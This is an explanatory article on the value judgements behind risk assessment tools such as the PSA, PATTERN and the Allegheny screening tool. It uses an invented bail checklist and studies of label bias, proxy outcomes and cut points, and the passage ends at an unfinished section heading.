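# Value judgements in building risk assessment tools: choosing the outcome, the variables, the treatment of missing data and the cut points

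## What a risk assessment tool is and how one is built

A risk assessment tool is a checklist or statistical model that scores people by the estimated chance of a future event, to inform a decision about them. The event may be a missed court date, a new arrest, a child's removal from home or a serious illness. A judge, prison official, social worker or doctor sees the score, or a label such as "high risk", and weighs it with what else they know. American courts and prisons have assessed risk since at least the 1930s, according to The Appeal's *Risk Assessment*, but for decades they relied mostly on the judgement of a psychologist or probation officer. A tool replaces some of that judgement with calculations based on past cases.

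### Where the tools are in use

At a bail hearing, a court decides whether to release someone before trial and on what conditions. A common tool for this is the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). Its official description is *How the PSA Works*, from Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (APPR), which supports the courts that use the tool. The PSA uses nine facts about a person's age, current charge and record to produce separate scores for missing a hearing, a new arrest, and a new arrest for violence. Each locality writes its own table matching scores to release conditions. The undated survey *Where Are PRAI Being Used* (PRAI stands for pretrial risk assessment instruments) counts 11 whole states, and 178 counties elsewhere, that use the PSA or one of a few other national tools.

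Judges also see scores at sentencing. In Virginia, a form for people whose main offence is a drug or property crime determines who is eligible for alternative sentencing, according to the Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission's *Sentencing Guidelines Data*. Federal prisons use a tool named PATTERN, which adds up points and sorts prisoners into minimum, low, medium and high risk. Eligible prisoners earn ten days of credit towards leaving prison early for every 30 days of approved programmes, and the National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024) notes that those who stay at minimum or low risk earn five more.

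In child protection, the best-known example comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff who take calls about suspected abuse or neglect see a score before they decide whether to open an investigation. The county's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* describes the score as the likelihood that a child will experience harm within two years. The county's earlier account, *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019), describes the score as a prediction of placement in foster care. Databases record placements but mostly do not record harm, so placement is used as a proxy outcome, a recorded event that stands in for harm.

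Welfare agencies score claims to choose which to investigate, and hospitals and insurers score patients to choose who gets extra care before they fall seriously ill. The harm from a wrong score varies greatly by setting, from a needless phone call from a nurse to a month in jail.

### Checklists and statistical models

A checklist has a short, fixed set of items, each worth some points, and the user adds up the points. A statistical model is a formula that a computer applies, sometimes to many variables. A variable is any piece of information about a person that the tool uses as input. The PSA uses nine variables, while the Allegheny tool uses hundreds. In *Constructing Recidivism Risk*, an article on tools that predict reoffending, Eaglin (2017) distinguishes checklists, whose developers name the variables in advance, from machine learning, in which the computer derives them from the data.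 Most of the tools in use at sentencing at the time were checklists.

A checklist is often a statistical model whose weights have been rounded to whole numbers. The PSA's points began as the output of a logistic regression, a standard method for estimating the chance of a yes-or-no event. The developers then rounded the results to make scoring easier, as Dr. Lowenkamp explained in remarks that Stanford Law School (2019) quotes. Other checklists skip the fitting and give every item one point, a method that Ernest Burgess conceived in 1928. Sheldon and Eleanor Glueck proposed unequal weights two years later. Eaglin reports that developers now regard fitted weights and one point per item as equally good at prediction.

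### Eight steps, on an invented checklist

Suppose a county wants a tool for bail hearings. The county and its data are made up, and the numbers are small so that a reader can check them.

1. State the decision. The judge must either release a person until trial or keep them in jail.
2. Define the outcome, which is the event the tool is built to predict, as recorded in the data. The developer settles on "misses at least one hearing before the case closes". Someone who misses a bus and someone who flees the state count the same. (If the recorded event differs from the one the judge cares about in a systematic way, and not just at random, the tool has label bias.)
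3. Assemble records. The developer takes the files of people the county released over the past few years. People who stayed in jail had no chance to skip a hearing, so they drop out.
4. Treat missing values. The neighbouring county does not share its conviction records. The developer could discard the affected files or fill each gap with an estimate, which statisticians call imputation. This one takes a shortcut and counts a blank as "no conviction".
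5. Select variables. Out of thirty or so candidates the developer keeps four: a missed hearing in the past two years, another charge pending at the time of arrest, any earlier conviction, and being under 23.
6. Fit weights. A logistic regression finds the numbers b0 to b4 that best match the old records in the formula ln(p / (1 − p)) = b0 + b1x1 + b2x2 + b3x3 + b4x4. Here p is the chance of a missed hearing, and each x is 1 if the item applies and 0 if not. Raising e to the power of b1 gives the odds ratio for the first item, meaning the factor by which that item multiplies the odds of the outcome when the other three stay the same. Say the four odds ratios come out at 4.1, 2.0, 1.8 and 2.2. The developer rounds them to 4, 2, 2 and 2, then halves them to get points of 2, 1, 1 and 1.
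7. Set cut points. A cut point is the score at which one risk category ends and the next begins. The developer labels a total of 3 or more "high risk" and expects judges to jail the people who get that label.
8. Test the result on people whose records played no part in the earlier steps.

For example, a court might use the tool to score Dana, a 21-year-old whom police have arrested for shoplifting. She missed a hearing fourteen months ago, has no other charge pending, and has no conviction on file.

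| Item | Points if yes | Dana |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Missed a hearing in the past two years | 2 | 2 |
| Another charge pending at arrest | 1 | 0 |
| Any earlier conviction | 1 | 0 |
| Under 23 at arrest | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 5 at most | 3 |

Dana's score only just makes her "high risk". She also moved from the neighbouring county last year, so her zero for convictions may mean that she has none or that the data are missing. For real cases, APPR's *PSA Requirements* (2022) forbids scoring by hand, to avoid human error, and mandates an automated system.

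### What a test measures

The county tries the checklist on 100 other people it released. The predicted chance beside each total is the share of people in the older records with that total who missed a hearing. Nobody in the new group scores 5.

| Total | Predicted chance | People | Missed a hearing | Came to every hearing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 5% | 40 | 2 | 38 |
| 1 | 15% | 20 | 3 | 17 |
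| 2 | 25% | 20 | 5 | 15 |
| 3 | 40% | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| 4 | 60% | 10 | 6 | 4 |

The base rate is the share of a population in which the outcome occurs, here 20 in 100. It depends heavily on which event the developer chooses and how long they watch for it. Among people who left federal prison in fiscal year 2019, the National Institute of Justice counted a new arrest or a return to federal custody for 27.0% within one year and 44.8% within three. *Federal Prisons* (2026), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, gives the same three-year figure of about 45%. If only new arrests for violence are counted, the three-year rate for the same people falls to 17.2%.

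AUC, short for "area under the curve", measures ranking as the chance that a random person with the outcome scores higher than a random person without it, with a tie counting as half. Pairing each of the 20 people who missed a hearing with each of the 80 who did not gives 1,600 pairs. Six of the 20 have a total of 4. Each of them outranks 76 of the 80 and ties with the other four, which counts as 78. Doing the same for the other 14 people and adding up all 20 results gives 1,250. The AUC is 1,250 divided by 1,600, or 0.78. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

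Real tools usually do a little worse than that. *Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment* (Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg, 2025) tested the PSA on 10,872 felony cases in New Mexico and found AUCs of 0.713 for missed hearings, 0.678 for new criminal activity and 0.584 for new violence. By the benchmarks the paper applies, an AUC above 0.71 is good. An outsider may find this generous, since a tool with an AUC of 0.71 still ranks nearly three pairs in ten in the wrong order.

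Calibration is agreement between predicted and observed rates. The invented checklist is perfectly calibrated, which would be unlikely in a real sample of 100. For example, it predicted that four of the ten people with a total of 3 would miss a hearing, and four did. AUC does not measure calibration. If the developer had written 80% beside the total of 4, the ranking and the AUC of 0.78 would be unchanged, but judges would be reading a false number. In the New Mexico results, 65.0% of people made their court dates in one judicial district and 78.9% did in another, yet the AUCs were 0.704 and 0.700. The PSA ranked people about equally well in both districts, but a percentage calculated in one could easily be wrong in the other.

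A tool can also be well calibrated overall but poorly calibrated for a particular group. The National Institute of Justice found that PATTERN overpredicts general reoffending for Black, Hispanic and Asian prisoners relative to white prisoners.

The remaining terms depend on the cut point. A false positive is a person the tool flags who would not have had the outcome, which here means they would have come to court. A false negative is a person the tool does not flag who then misses a hearing.

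| "High risk" starts at | People flagged | False positives | False negatives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 40 | 25 | 5 |
| 3 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| 4 | 10 | 4 | 14 |

Every row uses the same checklist, with the same AUC, and only the cut point differs. Dana goes home if it is 4. A developer who wanted the fewest mistakes would choose 4, which gives 18 errors, compared with 20 at 3 and 30 at 2. (Flagging nobody also gives 20.) But adding the two columns together assumes that jailing a person who would have come to court is as bad as releasing a person who does not come. Someone who disagrees will choose a different cut point. Lowering it from 3 to 2 catches five more people who would miss a hearing and jails fifteen more who would not, which is worthwhile only if a missed hearing is at least three times as bad as a needless stay in jail.

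The rarer the outcome, the larger the share of flagged people for whom it does not occur. In the New Mexico study, 1,388 people received the PSA's violence flag, and 87.3% of them, about 1,210, had no new violent offence on record before their cases closed. Among the 9,484 people without the flag, about 450 had a new violent offence on record.

### The steps that data cannot settle

Some of this work is statistical. Once the developer has fixed the outcome, the records and the variables, fitting the weights and counting the errors in a test are calculations. Other questions are moral or legal, and court files cannot settle them. They include whether a hearing missed because the defendant missed a bus should count as a failure to appear, how many needless jailings are acceptable to secure one court appearance, and whether it is fair to hold Dana's age against her, since without that item she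 scores 2 and goes home. Somebody makes these judgements whether or not anyone writes them down. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, observe that the choices and assumptions behind prediction-based decisions often stay implicit.

Eaglin's article is an early full statement of this claim for criminal justice. Eaglin examines each decision in building a sentencing tool, from collecting the data to placing the cut points, and argues that developers are settling contested questions of sentencing policy, mostly without guidance from the law. On this view, studies of accuracy cannot settle these questions, because a high AUC does not show that arrest was the right event to predict or that the law permits a given variable. Eaglin wants the public to have a say in these choices. Advocates of the tools reply that statistics are still more objective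 and consistent than a judge's guesswork. That may well be true, but it is compatible with Eaglin's claim, because a judge who guesses is also deciding how much risk to tolerate, only less visibly and perhaps differently from one day to the next. Eaglin's evidence comes largely from the tools' own manuals and development reports, which is enough to establish that developers made different choices from one another. How far a different choice would have changed anyone's score is a separate empirical question.

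## Stating the decision and asking whether prediction answers it

The invented county began with a clear decision, whether to release a person or keep them in jail. Real agencies often begin with a broader aim, such as protecting the public or helping the sickest patients. A model cannot predict who is "the sickest" because no hospital database records it. Somebody has to replace the aim with an event that the records contain, which data scientists call problem formulation.

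*Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) lists the outcomes that eight widely used tools predict as substitutes for their real goals. ImpactPro predicts healthcare costs to select patients for a high-risk care programme. Colleges use Navigate to find students who may drop out, but the outcome it predicts varies by college. Some colleges predict whether a student will still be enrolled next autumn and others whether the student will graduate within four years, so only some would count a student who finishes in five years as a success.

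### A car-loan project whose question kept changing

Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, are among the few researchers who have watched people do this work. One of them spent six months of 2017 as a data scientist at a large American internet company, which they call DataVector. A subsidiary, "CarCorp", collected the details of people with poor credit who wanted a car loan, and sold these "leads" to car dealers. It wanted better leads so that dealers would keep buying.

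Staff disagreed about what a good lead was. Some looked at the applicant's salary, others at whether the dealer had the right car in stock. They eventually defined a good lead as a person whom the dealer in question would finance, so the task became matching applicants to dealers. The data scientists needed the dealers' past decisions to do this. Few dealers shared them, since they gained little by doing so, and the team dropped the idea.

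The team turned next to credit scores, which matter a great deal to dealers. CarCorp could not lawfully get exact scores without the applicants' consent, but it had approximate ranges for about a tenth of its leads. Its suppliers drew the ranges differently, so that one supplier's 476–525 overlapped with another's 451–500. The business analysts then offered a rule of thumb from the trade, that a score above 500 greatly improves a person's chance of a loan, so the question became whether someone was above or below 500. Too many people fell in the 476–525 range, which straddles 500, and for them the models did barely better than chance. Free tax data did not help. The team could not tell whether a commercial dataset would help without buying it, and never bought it. Two months later the company halted the project.

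By then, a score above 500 was a proxy for a dealer's decision, which was itself a proxy for the quality of a lead. Matching gives most applicants some chance of reaching a dealer, but it repeats the dealers' past preferences, including their prejudices. With a cutoff of 500, people who score lower may never reach a dealer, though dealers might see applicants unlike their usual customers. Passi and Barocas do not call either version fairer. Which one is fairer depends on whether one cares more about widening access to loans or about changing dealers' habits.

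The staff never discussed the choice in those terms. It depended on the available data, the cost of more data and the needs of the business. A bias audit of the finished model would have come too late, because by then the auditor takes the question as given. This is one unfinished project at one company, and a public agency might behave differently, but it is good evidence that a team can end up answering a different question without anyone deciding to change the aim.

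### Three predictions at a bail hearing

The PSA, a finished tool for bail decisions, translates aims into predictions in the same way. APPR's *PSA Research Summary* (2021) gives the aims of the pretrial system as court appearance and the well-being and safety of the community, and then equates the second aim with a low chance of rearrest (a proxy with problems of its own). The PSA uses nine facts to make three predictions. Four of the facts count towards the score for missing court, seven towards the score for a new arrest, and five towards the flag for a new violent arrest. Age counts towards both arrest predictions but not towards missed court, while a missed hearing from more than two years ago counts only towards missed court.

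Keeping the predictions separate improves on ordinary practice. *A Risk Assessment of a Pretrial Risk Assessment Tool* (Faddoul, Ruhrmann and Lee, 2020) points out that a judge working without a tool does not have to separate the aim of getting a defendant to court from the aim of preventing crime. The judge can rely on a vague sense that the defendant is "risky" for both.

The missed-court score, however, combines people who have little in common. APPR counts a failure to appear when someone misses a hearing and the court responds with a warrant or something similar, whatever the reason for the absence. In *Defining Flight Risk*, Gouldin (2018) divides people who miss court into those who flee the area, those who stay but keep dodging the court, and those whose absence is easier to prevent and cheaper to put right. *Failures to Appear*, a page from a campaign website, lists everyday reasons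 for missing court, including a lack of transport, childcare or time off work.

Gouldin cites old national figures that give a rough idea of the proportions. Among felony defendants released before trial in 2009, 83% came to every hearing and 17% missed at least one. Of all those released, 13% missed a hearing but returned within a year, and 3% were still missing after a year. That 3% is not a count of people who fled, since a person can avoid court for a year without leaving the area.

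The difference matters under the federal Bail Reform Act, which lets a court hold a detention hearing if there is a "serious risk" that the defendant will flee. On Gouldin's reading, a general risk of missing court does not appear to be enough. Judges must also choose the least restrictive conditions that will reasonably assure appearance, and many states have a similar rule. A high missed-court score does not measure the chance of flight or show whether a text message reminder would be enough to get the defendant to court.

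Text message reminders can prevent some missed court dates. In *Automated Reminders Reduce Incarceration for Missed Court Dates*, Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 5,709 clients of a public defender's office in California to receive automated reminders or no reminders. The reminders reduced the share of clients with warrants for missed hearings from 12.1% to 9.7%, and the share jailed for missing court from 6.2% to 4.8%. This cheap measure, which needs no risk score, prevented one warrant for about every 42 people who received reminders, though earlier studies of reminders had mixed results. Four-fifths of the warrants remained, so forgetting is only part of the problem. Some of the remaining missed hearings may have little to do with the defendant. *What Predicts Failure to Appear for Court Hearings?* found that the likelihood of missing court in four Arizona counties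 depended partly on which jurisdiction handled the case.

### Predicting an event and preventing it

Suppose the invented county can offer one defendant a free lift to court. Dana has a total of 3 and a 40% chance of missing her hearing. Owen has a total of 4 and a 60% chance of missing his. Dana depends on an unreliable bus, and a lift would cut her chance to 10%. Owen would stay away because he expects to go to prison, and a lift would cut his chance only to 58%. If the county follows the ranking, it gives the lift to Owen and lowers his chance of missing the hearing by 2 percentage points, when giving it to Dana would have lowered hers by 30.

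To give lifts to the people they would help most, the county needs to know p0 − p1 for each person, where p0 is the chance of a missed hearing without a lift and p1 is the chance with one. A risk assessment tool estimates something like p0, but its score doesn't provide p1.

This gap is the first of seven objections that Wang and colleagues raise against what they call predictive optimization, the use of machine learning to make decisions about people by predicting their futures. One student may be likely to leave college because of poor marks and another because of a move to a different city, and extra tutoring will help only the first. A family in Allegheny County may get a high score because of abuse or because of poverty, and money would relieve only the poverty. The PSA is a points checklist, so it is a borderline case under their definition, but the objection applies to it equally because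 it concerns what a tool predicts rather than how it calculates the prediction.

Even p0 can't be read directly from old records, because the outcomes in them depend partly on what people did at the time. Wang and colleagues give the example of a hospital model in which patients with asthma appeared to have a lower risk of readmission. Doctors had been sending those patients to intensive care, where they received better treatment. If a hospital had given them less care because of their low scores, it would have removed the treatment that lowered their risk.

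Barabas, Dinakar and colleagues (2017), in *Interventions over Predictions*, want to change the purpose of risk assessment from prediction to diagnosis, so that it helps officials find out what is driving a person's risk and what would lower it. They think regression is the wrong method for this because it finds variables that are correlated with rearrest but may not cause it. In an example they borrow, heavy policing of a neighbourhood produces both more arrests and more resentment of the police, so resentment predicts rearrest. A course that made people less resentful would not reduce the policing, so it would not reduce the arrests either. They recommend experiments that randomly assign people to different kinds of help or supervision.

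This is right about what a court would ideally know, but that knowledge is scarce. Barabas and colleagues cite a count in which only 16% of the evaluations of criminal justice programmes in a large American survey used randomised experiments. Judges with full caseloads cannot wait for more experiments to be done.

### When a ranking is enough

Defenders of prediction reply that many decisions need only a forecast. The computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, whose argument Wang and colleagues set out and dispute, compare such decisions to carrying an umbrella, which depends only on whether it will rain because the umbrella has no effect on the rain. Their main real example is hip and knee replacement, which they treat as futile for a patient who dies between one and twelve months afterwards. They estimate that reassigning operations from the riskiest tenth of patients to healthier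 ones would avoid 10,512 futile operations. It would also postpone surgery for 38,533 people who would have lived, nearly four for each futile operation avoided.

Wang and colleagues object that predicting which patients will die does not show who would benefit from an operation, since patients who survive differ in how well they recover and how much they want the operation. They say they have encountered no real problem in which prediction alone is enough to identify the best response, but they concede that their objection is weaker if a hospital moves only the operations of the riskiest 1%.

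The reply is stronger when attention is scarce. Suppose a phone call cuts everyone's chance of missing court by a fifth, about the average effect of the text messages in California. The benefit of a call is then p0 ÷ 5, so ranking people by risk is the same as ranking them by benefit. If the invented county has time for ten calls, calling the ten people with a total of 4 prevents 1.2 missed hearings on average, compared with 0.1 for ten people with a total of 0. The county can then choose whom to call without knowing why each person might miss court. The argument fails when the proportional effect varies a lot from person to person, as it did with Dana, Owen and the lift, and you can't tell from a trial's average how much it varies.

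Agencies that reject scores still have to decide how to allocate their attention. Johnson and Zhang, whom Wang and colleagues discuss, observe that the usual alternative is a rule made of a few crude categories, with vague goals and effects that officials never test. Wang and colleagues reply correctly that officials could test those rules, but officials could also test scores.

Jail gets nearly everyone to court, so p1 is close to zero and the benefit, measured by attendance alone, is about equal to the risk. Ranking people by risk therefore works well on that measure, but it does not count the harm of jail or the possibility that a reminder or a lift to court would have been enough. The same formula can rank people for help or for detention, but using it for help is much easier to justify.

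### Scores that change the outcome

In *Making a Murderer*, Khosrowi and van Basshuysen (2024) imagine Tyler, an 18-year-old with no record whom police arrest for possessing drugs with intent to sell. A tool rates him as high risk, so a judge rules out probation and sentences him to five years in prison. There, a cellmate extorts money from him and he joins a gang for protection. Within six months of his release, he kills a man in a robbery. Anyone who later checks the tool against Tyler's record will count the rating as a correct prediction.

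The story requires that scores affect sentences and that prison makes people more likely to offend. A Wisconsin judge cited scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool, among the reasons for denying Eric Loomis probation, although the court later said it would have imposed the same sentence without them. Research finds that judges use scores, but unevenly, and more to soften sentences for low-risk defendants than to toughen them for high-risk ones. Several studies that compare similar defendants find more reoffending after prison, and some find it even after short stays in jail before trial. Khosrowi and van Basshuysen offer the story as a proof of concept and do not claim to have found a real case like Tyler's.

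Ordinary testing would not catch the problem. Their example of an irrelevant variable is blue hair, and some invented numbers show how it could become a good predictor. Say that 30% of people reoffend after probation and 45% after prison, whatever their hair colour. Judges send 80% of blue-haired defendants to prison, but only 20% of everyone else. The reoffending rates are then:

- blue hair: 0.8 × 45% + 0.2 × 30% = 42%
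- everyone else: 0.2 × 45% + 0.8 × 30% = 33%

A developer would find that blue hair predicts reoffending, and new records from the same courts would confirm it. The difference in reoffending between people with and without blue hair disappears only when the developer compares people who received the same sentence. Khosrowi and van Basshuysen therefore want tools to give separate predictions for prison and for probation, which no tool they know of does. These predictions would be hard to make well, because judges choose prison partly for reasons that are not recorded. Khosrowi and van Basshuysen do not call for a moratorium. A judge's hunch can also be self-fulfilling, and a low score may prevent a crime by keeping someone out of prison.

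With bail, the effect would mostly come later, since a person in jail cannot skip court. Barabas and colleagues cite research in which high bail, which often leads to detention, raised reoffending in the long run. The PSA also counts a past sentence of incarceration towards its new-arrest score, so a harsher sentence today can mean a higher score next time. In child protection, the decision may affect the predicted outcome more directly. Wang and colleagues report the political scientist Virginia Eubanks's criticism that a high score on the Allegheny tool brings a family more scrutiny, which raises the chance of the foster placement that the tool predicts.

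### What to write down before opening the data

Coston and Kawakami (2022), in *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, propose that developers work through a set of questions about whether the predictive task is legitimate, and document their answers. Wang and colleagues have a list of 27, and would put the burden of answering on the developer instead of on the tool's critics. Their 2023 draft calls predictive optimization "presumptively illegitimate", while the abstract of the 2024 journal version makes the narrower charge that it fails on its own terms. One can accept the burden of proof without accepting either verdict. For a bail tool, a developer should be able to answer at least these questions:

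1. What can the decision-maker actually do? The list should include reminders, lifts and a new hearing date as well as release and jail.
2. What is the aim, and which event stands in for it? If the team changes the event halfway through, as CarCorp's did, it should record who agreed and what borrowers, patients or defendants lose by the change.
3. Does the event combine people who need different responses? If flight and forgetting share a code in the court's database, the developer should find out whether anyone can separate them.
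4. What is the evidence that each response works, and for whom?
5. What is scarce? A ranking is useful for ten phone calls and pointless for a text message that everyone can have.
6. How might a high score bring about the event, and what records would reveal it?
7. What would happen without the tool? *Bridging prediction and intervention in social systems* (2025) describes a new tool as a change of policy, which officials should compare with the existing process.

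The seventh question should also cover simpler replacements. When COVID-19 vaccines were scarce, American officials set priorities by broad groups such as age and occupation. Wang and colleagues favour this approach because people could understand the groups and argue about them, and because it left room for reasons other than risk, such as gratitude to health workers. They also suggest lotteries among people who meet a minimum standard, but doubt that a lottery would suit bail.

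There is no point in building a tool if every score would lead to the same action, or if the useful response is cheap enough to give to everybody. If the law makes detention depend on a serious risk of flight and the records contain only missed hearings, the developer should not offer the score as grounds for detention, however high its AUC. If nobody knows whether the planned response helps, it should be tested in a trial before anyone builds the model. The invented county could start by texting all 100 people. If the California result held there, about 16 of them would miss a hearing instead of 20, and the county could then decide whether it still needed a score.

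## Defining the outcome

Suppose the county sends its text messages, finds that some people still miss court, and decides to build the score after all. To define "missed a hearing", someone has to decide whether turning up two hours late counts, whether an absence counts if the judge lets it pass, and how to treat a case that lasts two years. Tools that predict crime raise harder versions of these questions, because databases record only what police, prosecutors and courts did about the crimes they heard of.

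### Which event, how serious, and who records it

If a man leaves prison and punches a stranger five months later, the victim may call the police or just go home. The police may arrest the man, a prosecutor may charge him, and a court may convict him. If he is still under supervision, the authorities may return him to custody without waiting for a trial. A developer could use any of these events as the proxy outcome, and each one suits some people better than others.

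| Event | Who makes it happen | Who gains if the tool predicts it | Who loses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arrest | Police | People at risk from crimes that never lead to a conviction | People in heavily policed places, including innocent ones |
| Charge | Prosecutors | People whom police arrest on weak evidence | People in districts where prosecutors charge readily |
| Conviction | Courts, and defendants who plead guilty | People whose cases collapse, rightly or wrongly | Victims of crimes that nobody can prove |
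| Return to custody | Supervising officers and courts | Agencies that want to forecast their own caseload | People under strict supervision |

The federal prison tool PATTERN combines two of these events. Its general score predicts an arrest or a return to federal custody within three years of release, excluding traffic offences other than driving under the influence. Gerchick and Buskey (2022), in *Formal Statement of the American Civil Liberties Union*, told the Justice Department that this definition is unfair to people on supervised release, whom officers watch closely and often send back for breaking a condition of release. Missing an appointment with a supervising officer can count as a failure, as can robbing a bank.

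The same problem arises in deciding how serious an event must be to count. Counting only arrests for violence cuts the three-year rearrest rate for people leaving federal prison by more than half. This narrower outcome is closer to what most people fear, and a tool that predicts it would treat someone with a long record of petty theft more leniently. But it gives the developer fewer events to learn from. Suppose the invented county wanted to predict who would stay missing for a year, which is closer to flight. Going by the national figures, only three or four of its 20 absentees would qualify, too few to fit four weights. Developers therefore have a reason, unrelated to what a judge needs to know, to prefer a broad outcome.

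Outcome data also depend on who keeps the record. When the agency that acts on a score also produces the outcome, as with foster placement in Allegheny County, the tool partly predicts the agency's own habits. Insurers have excellent data on spending but much weaker data on illness.

### What label bias is

Write Y for the true outcome, meaning the thing the decision-maker cares about, and Y′ for the proxy outcome in the data. Let G be a group, which could be a race, a city or a type of offender. The proxy is free of label bias between groups a and b if, for every value y of the true outcome,

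E[Y′ | Y = y, G = a] = E[Y′ | Y = y, G = b]

where E means the average. Put less formally, people whose true outcomes are the same should on average have the same thing in their records, whichever group they belong to. Label bias is the failure of that equation.

Random error is a smaller problem. If police arrested half of all offenders, whoever and wherever they were, a tool that predicted arrest would report half the true chance of offending for everyone. The percentages would be wrong but the ranking would survive. Now suppose that two people each have a 40% chance of committing an assault that the police hear about. One lives in a city where police make an arrest in 54% of such cases, and the other in a city where they do so in 26%. Their chances of arrest are 21.6% and 10.4%. A perfect predictor of arrest would rate the first person twice as risky as the second, although they are equally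 dangerous. (The two arrest rates are real, and belong to Nashville and Memphis.)

Ordinary testing can't reveal label bias, because the test data also contain the proxy, Y′, in place of the intended outcome, Y. The tool would have a good AUC and perfect calibration, but both would be measured against arrests. Checking for label bias also requires someone to specify Y first, since a tool that predicts spending has no label bias if the aim is to predict spending.

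### The health programme that predicted spending

American hospitals and insurers use commercial tools to choose patients for extra care. By industry estimates, these tools score about 200 million people a year. Researchers can rarely examine how they work, but for *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) had one tool's inputs and scores, along with the patients' outcomes.

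At the hospital in the study, patients who scored above the 97th percentile were automatically put forward for the programme. Doctors received a prompt to consider it for patients who scored above the 55th. The tool used the previous year's insurance claims, including diagnoses, drugs and costs but not race, to predict the next year's total medical cost. The sample included 6,079 Black and 43,539 white insured patients from 2013 to 2015.

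The tool looked fair when measured against cost but not when measured against illness. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8, a difference of 26.3%. Blood tests and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients had more severe diabetes, hypertension, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score.

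The cause was the gap between needing care and getting it. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than care for White patients, so the equation above does not hold. Black patients had less surgery and saw fewer specialists, but had more emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including transport, the demands of work and childcare, distrust of the health system and the way doctors treat Black patients.

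A count of chronic conditions is also a proxy, because it includes only conditions that a doctor has diagnosed. Black patients in the sample made fewer outpatient visits, so the count may well omit more of their illness than of white patients'. If so, the true gap was wider than 26.3%.

The researchers then built three models on the same data. They trained each model in the same way on a random two-thirds of the sample, left out race, and changed only the outcome it predicted. The table shows whom each model put in the top 3% of the remaining third.

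| Outcome the model predicts | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% | Black share of the top 3% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the outcome from cost to illness nearly doubled the Black share of the patients selected, but the selected group then accounted for 12.1% of spending instead of 16.5%. Cost, avoidable cost and illness are all defensible outcomes. Obermeyer and colleagues accept that the programme existed partly to save money, but they add that such programmes work mainly by preventing medical crises, which is an argument for predicting avoidable cost.

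People often quote a bigger change from this study, from 17.7% to 46.5%. It comes from a different exercise, in which the researchers replaced healthier white patients above the original tool's threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The change measures how far the original list was from that standard, which none of the three new models came close to meeting.

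Doctors could have corrected the scores when making the final enrolment decisions, but they did so very little. Of the patients they enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Picking at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Picking those with the worst predicted health from the same groups would have given 26.9%.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own national data on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Replacing cost with an index that combined cost and health cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. The fix was easy because medical records already contained better data, such as blood test results, but criminal justice has no comparable measurements.

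### Arrest as a proxy for offending

There is ample evidence that police are more likely to arrest members of racial minorities for drug and traffic offences. Many researchers who test risk tools therefore prefer to use arrests for violence as the outcome, because police have less discretion over them. They also point out that the racial mix of people arrested for violence roughly matches what victims report in surveys.

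Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, checked this by counting how often violent incidents led to an arrest. They used about 3.5 million incidents that police in 16 states reported to the FBI between 2007 and 2016. Each incident had one victim and one offender, both recorded as Black or white.

| Offence | Arrest rate, white offenders | Arrest rate, Black offenders |
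| --- | --- | --- |
| Murder | 73% | 67% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |

For every offence, police arrested white offenders at a higher rate than Black offenders, the opposite of what critics of arrest data usually fear. Much of the gap reflects where the incidents happened. In Memphis, 89% of simple assaults had a Black offender and 26% led to an arrest. In Nashville the figures were 57% and 54%. Within each city, police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates. But Memphis accounts for half of the Tennessee incidents with a Black offender and only 5% of those with a white one, so its low arrest rate mainly lowers the state's rate for Black offenders. Detroit has the same effect in Michigan.

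Fogliato and colleagues offer two explanations for the low arrest rates in such places. Police may put less effort into less serious crimes when the victims are Black, or residents who distrust the police may be less willing to help them. The data can't distinguish between these explanations. When the researchers adjusted for the circumstances of each crime, the remaining link between race and arrest changed size, and sometimes direction, depending on which incidents they included. They conclude that no single number summarizes the effect of race.

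A tool trained on Tennessee's arrests would underestimate how many people in Memphis go on to commit an assault. That may benefit the people it scores at the expense of their likely victims, who also live in Memphis. The tool would also underestimate the risk posed by sex offenders, since only about a quarter of reported rapes lead to an arrest.

The direction of label bias depends on the offence. Arrests probably exaggerate Black people's share of drug offending and understate their share of assaults and robberies. A tool that predicts any arrest combines both errors, and nobody knows their net effect. Tests of PATTERN found that it overpredicts reoffending for Black prisoners, but they measured reoffending by arrests and returns to custody, so they do not settle whether it overpredicts their actual crimes.

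The study covers only crimes that police know about, and according to estimates from the national victim survey, only about two in five violent victimisations in 2019 were reported to police. Some of the people arrested will have been innocent, and the FBI data list most Hispanic people as white. Even so, the differences between cities are so large that it is hard to keep treating violent arrests as a neutral measure of violence.

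### Rearrest or reconviction

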